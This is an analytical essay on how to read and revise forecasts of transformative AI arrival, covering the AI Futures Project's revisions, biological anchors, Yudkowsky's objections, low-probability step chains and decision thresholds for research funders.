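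Four months later, much of the change had reversed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The modellers describe this as adjusting to evidence as it arrived. But Kokotajlo had written in December that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and expected his next update to go that way. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made part of it, so some of April's change may have belonged in the December forecast.

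The August revision changed what the model could do more than it changed the forecast date. The AI Futures Project added coding uplift, revenue and a simulation of the training run needed to put better software to use. It also made all the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as was technically feasible. Previously, some of the modellers had assumed this pace, while their documentation implied an allowance for government intervention and other slowdowns.

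A clarification like this can change a probability as much as a real discovery. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 at the fastest feasible pace, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out by then. The overall probability is 0.8 × 40%, or 32%. If the forecaster switches between reporting the fastest-pace probability and the overall one, the published figure changes by eight percentage points even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed.

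The November revision was the largest response to a single piece of evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's investigation of Anthropic to estimate that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4%. They now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

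Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and its input distributions, and discarded every run that didn't match the 1.7x estimate. The median of the remaining runs was February 2027. This method isolates the effect of the evidence well, because the equations stay the same. But so few runs matched that either something unlikely had happened or the model was wrong. They suspected the model and looked for the fault, but reached no firm conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, though most of these also drew on recent reports from Anthropic.

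The 1.7x estimate is uncertain. METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores, and it attributed 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, which gives 1.72x. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the speed-up were 1.1-fold, AI would account for only about 1.08x, far too small to support the new dates. The 80% share is also uncertain, because METR guessed it.

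In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were making changes they should have made months before. He notes that six weeks before METR's report, an Anthropic document had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. If he is right, the forecasters moved from 2030 to 2027 partly because they had been slow to respond to earlier evidence.

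New evidence is easier to recognise when the forecaster published a specific prediction beforehand. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, for example, the author had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be around 20 times as long, and he shifted his forecast towards faster progress. He also reports that the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's, so the surprise applied to one kind of work.

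### Forecasts of different things

Sometimes a forecast appears to change because someone has compared numbers that measure different things. After the December 2025 update, newspapers reported a long delay in Kokotajlo's forecast. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some of them had compared his earlier most likely year with his new median. The most likely year and the median are two years apart in the distribution Ord describes, so comparing them would show a two-year delay even if the forecast had not changed. Several newspapers also attributed the default dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's inputs.

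The largest change in the record comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. According to Forethought, the site's average forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. The passage of time accounts for five years of that 45-year drop, so the forecast date moved about 40 years earlier.

Even on Metaculus, the date depends on the question, because the site asks separately about a weak and a strong form of general AI. The 2023 survey of AI researchers likewise had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared those dates with a combined forecast from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, which gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The gap between 2030 and the survey's dates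 may combine real disagreement, different definitions and two more years of evidence, and the medians don't show how much each contributes.

Readers also need to know a forecast's conditions. Suppose a panel gives an 80% chance that some kind of AI will arrive this century, and a median date of 2050 if it does. The probability of arrival by 2050 is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, but a reader who saw only the median would think it was 50%.

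The wording of a question affects the forecast even when the milestone stays the same. The AI Futures Project points out that researchers in the 2023 survey gave very different answers depending on whether the question asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. A change between two surveys is meaningful only if both asked the question the same way.

### Small shifts in one direction

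A shift smaller than the model's error can still be meaningful, because much of that error affects the old and new forecasts equally. For example, if a model's dates are always five years too late and new data move its median from 2040 to 2038, the two-year change can still be right even though both dates are wrong. This reasoning is strongest when the modeller keeps the equations and replaces only the data, as Crox did when he put measured growth rates into Davidson's model.

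Small shifts can also add up. Suppose each update raises the probability by four points, with a random error of five. One update is weak evidence of a real change. If the errors are independent, their combined size grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so after nine updates the total rise is 36 points and the error is 15. If the same mistake affected every update, the error would be 45 points, and the series would be no more informative than a single update.

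A long run of revisions in one direction may also mean that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, in which case a reader should move further in that direction than the latest published figure. Cotra suspected this of herself in 2022. A large change would make people doubt her earlier judgement, so she had a reason to move in small steps. But she also described pressure to shorten her timelines, because most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short.

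The recent record only partly fits the slow-reaction account. Metaculus's forecast moved earlier over several years, but the AI Futures Project changed its forecast to later dates in 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026. Many of the forecasters who changed their dates in November 2026 had read the same METR report, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than several. Forecasters as a group expected more progress in 2025 than occurred, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that this shouldn't change their views much.

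Epoch AI adds that forecasters can agree about future benchmark scores and still expect AGI at very different times, because some think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. A run of unexpectedly high scores should change a forecast much more if the forecaster trusts benchmarks.

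## What a very high or very low result would show

How far a timeline model should change someone's mind depends on how much they trust it. Bayes' rule makes this exact by treating the model's output as evidence. The reader asks how much more probable that output is if transformative AI will arrive by the year in question than if it will not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the reader's odds:

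odds after seeing the output = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by some year, or odds of 2 to 3. A model then gives a probability below 10%, and the reader thinks such a low output is six times as likely if transformative AI will not arrive by then as if it will. Dividing the reader's odds by six gives 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. The table adds invented likelihoods for the other outputs the model might have given.

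| Model's output | Likelihood if it will arrive | Likelihood if it will not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1/6 | 10% |
| 10% to 90% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 43% |
| Above 90% | 0.42 | 0.07 | 6 | 80% |

The reader's new estimate need not match the model's output. If the model had given 2%, this reader would still end at 10%, because the table groups all outputs below 10% together. Someone who trusted the model less, and thought a low output only twice as likely if transformative AI will not arrive as if it will, would end at 25%.

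A middling result usually changes a reader's estimate very little. Scott Alexander reacted to Cotra's report in roughly this way in his Astral Codex Ten review. The Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s and a survey of researchers gave a date in the 2060s, so Cotra's date in the 2050s was about the average of what Alexander already believed. He saw no need to work out exactly how much to change his estimate.

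In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky describes the model as a tool for moving people away from the intuition that transformative AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. If such a person starts at 2%, the ratio for a middling output raises that only to 2.2%. The steps inside the model may persuade them more than the probability it produces. For example, someone who dismisses the idea because they think no foreseeable computer could match a brain has a reason to reconsider when they learn that brain-sized networks may be affordable within about a decade.

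Nobody can look these likelihoods up, because there is no long record of similar models applied to similar transitions with known outcomes. Readers have to judge them from how the model behaves and how its author chose the inputs.

### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), accepts most of the criticisms of Cotra's model but still finds it useful. He contrasts it with a climate model, which he understands to include every major factor and give a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out factors he considers almost certain to matter. It treats transformative AI as the product of one enormous training run, whereas he expects narrow systems to earn money, attract investment and generate data until some combination of them can automate much of science.

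He therefore used the model to say which probabilities would be hard to defend.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's own probability | Lowest he could sympathise with | Highest he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | About 33% | 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run that the brain comparison suggests they might need. They would also have had 40 years to solve other problems. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. He saw plausible scenarios for transformative AI by 2036, especially if profits from AI brought in more investment, but every one needed several uncertain things to go right.

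Cotra argued in her report, which *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes, that the brute-force route sets a latest date for transformative AI. If that route works at a known cost, somebody can build transformative AI once they can afford it, and a cheaper route would only bring the date forward. She concluded that this reasoning alone would make her probabilities underestimates, but other distortions pushed them up, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky calls the estimate a soft upper bound on the date.

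Some of his figures come from general caution. He says that, on most topics, being mildly surprised if something didn't happen corresponds to a probability of 60% to 65%. For transformative AI by 2060, he lowered this to 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof.

### How faster growth broke the ceiling for 2036

A bound can depend on the same inputs as a point estimate. Karnofsky set the 50% ceiling partly because, if long-horizon training turned out to matter, developers were very unlikely to have enough compute by 2036. He thought Cotra's simple growth estimates could be improved a lot, but he did not expect better ones to lead to radically different conclusions.

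At Cotra's growth rates, affordable effective compute reaches about 3 × 10^31 FLOP in 2036. This is enough for the lifetime anchor but falls short of the median for the short-horizon network. If we treat the anchor medians as exact, her weights give 5%. (Her full model gave about 15%.)

If only the growth rate changes, the same weights give a probability of 65%. This calculation starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and assumes that effective compute grows at Epoch AI's measured rate until 2030, then at Cotra's slower rate. By 2036 it reaches about 4 × 10^35 FLOP, above the median for the medium-horizon network.

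This breaks Karnofsky's ceiling without any new claim about brains or horizon lengths. He also set the ceiling because fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and training environments, and because he saw no particular reason to expect a cheaper paradigm by then. Those reasons could still support a probability below 50%, but lack of compute no longer does.

The lower bounds have held up better. Faster growth makes transformative AI more likely by any given year, so it can't undermine a claim that the probability is at least 10%, which is what Karnofsky needed when he chose what to work on. Slower growth would have threatened the lower bounds but not the upper ones. Before relying on a bound, a reader should find out which input would make it false if wrong, and then check the evidence for that input.

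### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks biological anchors don't set any upper or lower bound. He argued this in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a fictional dialogue that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length.

His main example is Moravec, who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for 2010 (Karnofsky gives the forecast as 2010 to 2020). Computers reached the power Moravec had projected for 2010 in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Moravec's figure for the brain, 10^13 FLOP per second, is at the bottom of the range Carlsmith later gave.

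Yudkowsky accepts that Moravec left out training, but thinks the deeper mistake is assuming that human-level AI will need as much computation as the brain uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. People know much less about how either turns computation into thought, and Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance can't justify the assumption.

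Karnofsky replied that he would take an analysis based on power use seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, and systems with an insect's power supply would have to show roughly insect-like abilities. He thought computation came close to meeting the equivalent conditions and that no rival measure did.

The dispute over the upper bound is harder to settle. The bound fails if the brute-force route doesn't work with any amount of computation. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT, trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design would probably be enough. Language models have improved enormously since then, which favours Karnofsky, but developers also added training in reasoning, so they have not tested the exact approach Yudkowsky doubted.

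Yudkowsky also tested the model against past progress. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, they made AI about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using the methods of 2006 should then be able to match any 2021 system with 50 times the computing power that system used. He thought this was plainly false, since researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train deep networks.

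Mark Xu, a commenter on the essay, suggested that each algorithm improves with more computing up to some limit, and that a new algorithm raises the limit. Chess programs fit this description. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware would have made the necessary computing well over 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware mattered more by this measure, but reaching the playing strength of 2015 required better software, because the old programs could not use enough computing to get there.

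So the upper bound holds only if a current method keeps improving until it meets the requirement, or if researchers find a successor whenever the current one stalls. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, defended the second possibility, arguing that researchers generally develop new paradigms once they have enough computing power to experiment with them. If he is right, compute is a reasonable guide to dates even though nobody can foresee the methods. But if new paradigms depend on rare insights, a compute-based forecast can be wrong by decades in either direction.

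Yudkowsky expected the error to make the forecast dates too late. In his dialogue, an imagined Open Philanthropy spokesman replies that a paradigm shift could also reveal that AI needs more compute than anyone thought, as happened to Moravec. Yudkowsky answered that new methods would probably learn less like evolution and more like a child, and so need less compute. He has been right about the direction of the error so far, though the systems of 2026 still use deep learning, and Cotra's largest error was about ordinary algorithmic progress.

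### Always about thirty years

Yudkowsky's last complaint was about Cotra's median date, which was 32 years away. He cited an observation by the writer Charles Platt, now known as Platt's law, that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away.

Suppose a method always forecasts that transformative AI is 30 years away. It will give the same answer whether AI is ten years away or a century away, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its output can't help anyone tell these cases apart. The method will be right once, 30 years before AI arrives, and nobody will know at the time.

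The evidence for the law is mixed. Moravec's forecast and one Kurzweil made in 2001 were both for 22 years ahead. The writer Vernor Vinge said 30 years in 1993, but he knew about the law and may have been joking. Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line on a chart of past forecasts collected by the research group AI Impacts, and the fit looked good by eye. Karnofsky objected that judging by eye ignores outliers. Barnett then fitted a regression line, which implied that a forecast made in 2020 should be more than 30 years out. When he dropped every forecast of a date after 2100, a cut he admitted was arbitrary, the law fitted better and the median wait was 25 years. Alexander concluded that forecast dates had clearly moved later between the 1960s and the 2020s, but not obviously since 1980.

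In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky also questions why the resemblance should be embarrassing. At the time, he expected transformative AI around 2060, and on that view "a few decades" had been a good answer for several decades. He thought Moravec's forecast was impressive for its time, since most people would have said that transformative AI would never happen. Yudkowsky expected it sooner than Karnofsky did, so he had even more reason to admire the forecast.

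This is a good defence of the accuracy of past forecasts, but a weaker defence of how informative they were. A forecaster who always says "a few decades" will look accurate for a long time without learning anything from the state of AI.

### Whether the model could have given another answer

A better check is to run the same method at a different time. If the method tracks progress, the forecast date stays roughly the same from year to year, so the wait shrinks, or the date changes because the user has learned something. Under Platt's law, the date moves a year later every year.

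Cotra's method passes this test. With her growth rates and a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the simple formula gives a wait of 25.6 years from 2020. By 2025, at the growth rate Epoch AI measured, effective compute had grown by about 5.1 of those ten orders of magnitude. Running the formula from 2025, with her growth rates for the future, cuts the wait to 12.4 years and moves the forecast date about eight years earlier.

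The method could also have given a different answer in 2020. With Hobbhahn's inputs, the median is 2036, and with Alexander's it is around 2065. But this flexibility also lets a modeller adjust uncertain inputs until the date looks sensible, which was Yudkowsky's complaint. A formula that can give any date is informative only if its user chooses the inputs without looking at the date, or would publish the answer even if it looked absurd.

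A model's estimates can also agree because of the formula that produces them. Alexander noticed that four of Cotra's six anchors, including two exotic ones, gave dates within 20 years of 2050, and wondered whether they were converging on the truth, but the formula produces most of the agreement. The medians for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors span 6.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about three million. At Cotra's growth rates, each order of magnitude shifts the date by only 2.6 years, so the resulting dates differ by only about 17 years.

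### The chance that the model is wrong

A very low output has a further limit. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about tiny risk estimates such as those for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. An argument that gives a probability of one in a billion is almost never reliable enough for a reader to adopt that figure, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far greater than one in a billion. The overall probability has two parts:

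P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(flawed) × P(event if flawed)

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5%. A reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is seriously wrong, and would put the probability at 30% in that case. The reader's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

| Model's output | Estimate with a 10% chance of error and 30% if wrong |
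|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 99.5% | 93% |

Lowering the model's output from 0.5% to 0.01% reduces the overall estimate by less than half a percentage point. With these numbers, the overall estimate stays between 3% and 93% whatever the model's output. Justifying an estimate outside that range requires better reasons to trust the model, because refining its calculation changes only the output.

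The 10% should be the chance of error after the reader has seen the output, and an odd output makes an error more likely. Suppose 10% of models are seriously flawed, and 20% of flawed models give outputs below 1%, compared with 2% of sound models. By Bayes' rule, a model that gives such an output has a 53% chance of being flawed. The estimate then rises to about 16%, more than four times its earlier value. Lifland and colleagues reasoned similarly when they had trouble getting their model to reproduce METR's findings at Anthropic and looked for a fault in the model.

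The 30% also has to come from a source other than the model, such as a survey or a model with different equations. If the reader gives the event only a 5% chance when the model is wrong, the estimate falls to just under 1%.

### A chain of ten steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, gives one of the lowest published forecasts. It was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, and its milestone follows the contest's definition, which is AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is much stricter than AI that automates research, because it includes physical work and limits what the AI can cost.

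They split the forecast into ten steps and estimated each one's probability, assuming all the earlier ones had succeeded. The last column below shows what their final probability would be if that row's step were certain and the other estimates stayed the same.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Final answer if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
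| AI can learn its tasks faster than people do | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 2.5% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.7% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 0.9% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.6% |
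| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. A critic who rejects every worry about wars, regulation and depressions is left with the first five, which still multiply to only 1.1%. Raising any one of the ten to 100% would not bring the product of all ten above 2.5%.

In a long chain, a small bias in every step can greatly change the result. If ten steps multiply to 0.4%, their average probability (the geometric mean) is 58%. An average of 75% would give 5.6%, and 80% would give 10.7%. A forecaster who is unsure about each step and lowers every probability out of caution ends up extremely confident that the outcome won't happen.

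Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge that multiplying the probabilities of so many steps is a trick. Their framework gives 41% by 2100, so it can produce answers that aren't close to zero and passes the test used above. The 2100 figure shows that their low estimate for 2043 depends heavily on the deadline, but it doesn't show that the probabilities they gave each step are right.

A more specific objection is that the steps may overlap. In the discussion under the paper's forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one commenter asked what the 60% for algorithms meant. The argument for that figure drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong in practice. Later steps then lowered the overall probability again for algorithms that worked but learned too slowly. If the 60% already allowed for such failures, the estimate counted them twice.

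The conditions matter even more. If researchers have invented algorithms for nearly all human work, AI probably already speeds up the design of chips, robots and factories, so the later steps should be much more likely than they look today. In the same discussion, a commenter who is apparently one of the paper's authors accepts only part of this. An AI that takes 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 operations to train can't help build the computers needed for its own training. Its weaker predecessors could help, but the commenter argues that experience with them gives no reason to expect an explosion in the construction of chip factories and power plants.

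In a separate forum comment, Christiano calls this kind of question the bigger crux. He thinks automating research and development would radically shorten timelines and is among the most important considerations in any forecast.

A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on whether AI automates most research and development early enough to matter. It assumes a 30% chance of this once the algorithms exist and, if it happens, an 80% chance for each of the steps for learning, running costs, robots and chips. It otherwise uses the paper's figures. The final probability rises from 0.4% to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even 3% unlikely.

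### The steps in 2026

By late 2026 the first step looks considerably more likely than it did in 2023, given how quickly AI has improved at coding. The evidence for the second step is mixed, because AI still does much worse on work that calls for judgement than on tasks a computer can mark.

The step on running costs had the lowest probability in the chain, 16%, so new evidence about it could change the answer most. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. If they cut running costs only half as fast, in orders of magnitude, the same work would still become about 10,000 times cheaper between 2026 and 2043. That makes 16% look low, although a system that can do every job may need far more computation per hour than today's systems.

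The measurements of coding ability provide almost no evidence about robots and little about chip and power production. The growth of training runs is also a poor guide to that production, because running a workforce of AI systems could take much more hardware than training one.

The passage of time has hardly changed the probability of the last five steps. Together they had a 38% chance of success over 20 years. If the risk is the same every year and three years have passed without a derailment, the chance of success over the remaining 17 years is 44%.

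A reader in 2026 might therefore put the first step at 90%, the next four at 60% each and the last five at a combined 44%. The product is 5%, which is about 13 times the paper's figure but still very low. Events before 2043 can show that the paper's inputs were too low, as several now appear to be, but they can't refute its forecast of 0.4%.

A reader in 2023 could have found reason for caution by applying the model-error formula. With a 10% chance that the chain was badly wrong, and a 30% probability of transformative AI if it was, the estimate was 3.4%. To keep it below 1%, the reader would have had to put the chance of a serious error at about 2% or less. Few people could claim that much confidence in ten judgements about technology and politics over 20 years.

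### When an extreme output is informative

An extreme result should change readers' minds substantially if it holds under every set of inputs and equations that an informed critic could defend. Some claims about compute meet this test. For a developer to afford the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP by 2028, effective compute would have had to grow almost 180-fold every year from 2020, compared with the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI measured. No reasonable change to the growth rate would close that gap. Transformative AI may still be possible by 2028, because a route that needs less compute may exist. Karnofsky's ceiling for 2036 looked similarly secure in 2021, but revising one growth rate was enough to overturn it.

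The modeller should also have fixed the inputs before seeing the result, and the same method should give noticeably different answers for other deadlines or starting years. Otherwise the result may depend more on the modeller's expectations, or on the number of steps in the chain, than on anything about AI.

Agreement from a second model helps to the extent that the two models would fail for different reasons. Suppose both models give a probability of 0.5%, each has a 10% chance of serious error, and the reader would estimate 30% if both were wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time and the reader's overall estimate is 0.8%. If half of each model's chance of error comes from an assumption they share, both are wrong about 5% of the time and the overall estimate is 2%. Two models that take their growth rates from the same study are closer to the second case.

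## Finding the probability at which a decision changes

A forecast can change by more than the model's error without changing what its reader should do. To check, the reader can choose one action and work out how probable transformative AI must be for that action to be worth taking. This probability is the action's decision threshold, and a change in the forecast affects the choice only if it moves the forecast probability across that threshold.

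### The rule for a yes-or-no choice

Suppose a foundation is considering a research programme that would help only if transformative AI arrives by 2036. The programme costs c whether or not that happens. If it does happen, the programme produces a benefit b, measured in the same units as the cost. If the probability of arrival by 2036 is p, the average gain from paying for the programme is p × b − c, and the gain from doing nothing is zero. The foundation should therefore act if

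p > c/b

Say one model puts p at 25% and another puts it at 45%. The table gives the average gain from acting under each estimate.

| Benefit | Threshold | Gain if p is 25% | Gain if p is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10c | 10% | 1.5c | 3.5c |
| 3c | 33% | −0.25c | 0.35c |
| 2c | 50% | −0.5c | −0.1c |

The choice of model changes the foundation's decision only when the threshold lies between 25% and 45%, which means a benefit between 2.2 and 4 times the cost. If the benefit is ten times the cost, both estimates favour the programme, and if it is only twice the cost, both count against it.

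The benefit b is the difference this programme would make, which can be small even if transformative AI is the most important event of the century. If the programme has a one in ten chance of producing anything useful, b is a tenth of what success would be worth. If another funder would have paid for it anyway, b is close to zero.

A programme may also be worth something if transformative AI arrives late or never. If that value is a, the threshold becomes (c − a)/(b − a). With b = 3c and a equal to 40% of the cost, the threshold falls from 33% to 23%, so acting is now justified at the 25% estimate too. Redesigning a programme to increase a can therefore help people who disagree about dates agree on whether to act, even when better forecasting might not.

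The benefit, b, is often harder to estimate than the probability. The two models' probabilities differ by a factor of 1.8, while reasonable people can easily disagree by a factor of ten about how much a research programme would help, and a tenfold change in b changes the threshold tenfold.

### What it is worth to know which estimate is right

The foundation could pay someone to find out which model is right before it chooses. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, rather than choosing now.

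Suppose the foundation thinks each model is equally likely to be right, so its own probability is 35%. With b = 3c, it would act, for an average gain of 0.05c. If it could first learn which estimate was right, it would act at 45%, for an average gain of 0.35c, and do nothing at 25%, for a gain of zero. These average 0.175c, which is 0.125c more than it would gain without the information. On a programme costing $10 million, the foundation should therefore pay up to $1.25 million to learn which estimate is right. With b = 10c, it would act whichever estimate was right, so the information is worth nothing.

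All of the value comes from the half of cases in which the foundation would learn that the probability was 25% and avoid a loss of 0.25c.

The study's value falls faster than its accuracy. If it identifies the right model 80% of the time, a low result brings the foundation's estimate down to 29%, and the study is worth 0.065c, about half as much as a perfect one. At 60% accuracy, a low result brings the estimate down only to 33%, and the study is worth 0.005c. Below about 58% accuracy, no result would stop the foundation from acting, so the study has no value.

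Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient at once, order a test first or do neither. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and order the test only if it is between them. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

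The same calculation applies to forecasting research. Suppose b = 3c and a study is equally likely to raise or lower the foundation's estimate by ten percentage points.

| Estimate before the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.025c |
| 30% | 0.10c |
| 33.3% | 0.15c |
| 35% | 0.125c |
| 40% | 0.05c |
| 45% | 0 |

If the study costs 0.05c, it is worth buying when the estimate lies between about 27% and 40%. A foundation that estimates 20% should reject the programme without further research, and one that estimates 50% should fund it.

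Waiting for the result can also reduce the benefit. If the study takes a year and starting late loses 10% of b, the study's value in the 35% case falls from 0.125c to about 0.06c. With b = 10c, the same delay reduces the expected benefit by 0.35c, with no offsetting gain.

### A funder that published its thresholds

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead's announcement listed the fund's probabilities and the values they would have to reach for someone to win. In the contest, AGI meant AI that changes the economy as profoundly as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

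| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |
| Loss of control of AI causes extinction or a comparable loss, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

Beckstead gave three reasons for rewarding only large changes: they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work, they would be easier to recognise, and few people were trying to produce them. An essay that moved the probability for 2043 from 20% to 30% would not reach either threshold, though it could win a smaller prize for informing the fund. The claim about 2100 had no upper threshold, presumably because the fund already considered AGI this century likely and would have acted much the same at 90%.

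These marks are less exact than a threshold of c/b, because the fund made many grants, each with its own threshold, and described the marks as positions that would significantly alter its thinking. They still show roughly how wide a range of probabilities was compatible with the same strategy.

By Bayes' rule, the evidence needed a likelihood ratio of 3.3 to raise the probability from 20% to 45%, and 12 to raise it to 75%. It needed a ratio of 1/2.25 to lower the probability from 20% to 10%, and about 1/8 to lower it to 3%.

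The fund also could not expect to reach the upper mark often. A forecaster at 20% who expects no systematic drift must put the chance of ever reaching 45% at 44% or less, because a higher chance would make the average future estimate greater than 20%. The same argument limits the chance of ever reaching 75% to 27%. It applies to any planned investigation and is a useful check on hopes that a study will produce a dramatic answer.

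The prizes were large because the fund thought wrong answers could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. If a change of mind redirected $300 million and made it 5% more effective, it would be worth $15 million, ten times the top prize. But FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest ended, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. It kept the question about 2043 and planned to divide $225,000 among six essays.

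*Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, a forum post from November 2022, objected that the contest could draw people away from working out how to keep AI under control. A method that worked would lower the fund's probability of catastrophe, and it would be worth having for its own sake. Whether a forecast is worth making therefore depends partly on what the forecasters would otherwise have done.

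### Whether better forecasts have changed decisions

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold, extends this complaint to the whole field. He estimates that effective altruists, who try to direct money to where it does the most good, have put close to $100 million into forecasting, and he finds hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. As an example of work that feels productive, he describes correcting a market on an AI question from 57% to 53%. That correction would change a single yes-or-no choice only if the benefit is between about 1.75 and 1.9 times the cost.

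The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on safeguards for more capable models, as well as research at American and British government agencies. He says confidentiality prevents him from publishing most of the details, which makes the claim hard to check, and he acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter.

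His clearest public example concerns Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. Participants in a forecasting tournament predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, but progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The institute's chief executive says the funder told him that these results helped prompt its call for better benchmarks. The tournament was useful because it showed that one kind of evidence would not settle a dispute. This is a finding about the value of information, and nobody had to change their date for transformative AI to use it.

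### One average or a range

Beckstead described the fund's figures as fair betting odds, meaning the fund would have been about equally willing to bet on either side. Someone who treats probabilities as betting odds can always combine several estimates into one. For example, if they think 25% and 45% are equally likely to be right, their probability is 35%.

When a funder makes a single choice with no chance to learn more, only this average probability matters. The gain p × b − c is a straight line in p, so the average of the gains at 25% and 45% is the gain at 35%. Equal odds of 0% and 70% would give the same average gain. A funder who dislikes risk has a different threshold but can still rely on the average alone, because transformative AI either arrives by the date or doesn't, and the average fixes the chance of each.

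The spread of the estimates matters if the foundation can learn more before deciding or change course later. With b = 3c, finding out which estimate is right is worth 0.125c if the estimates are 25% and 45%, but 0.5c if they are 0% and 70%.

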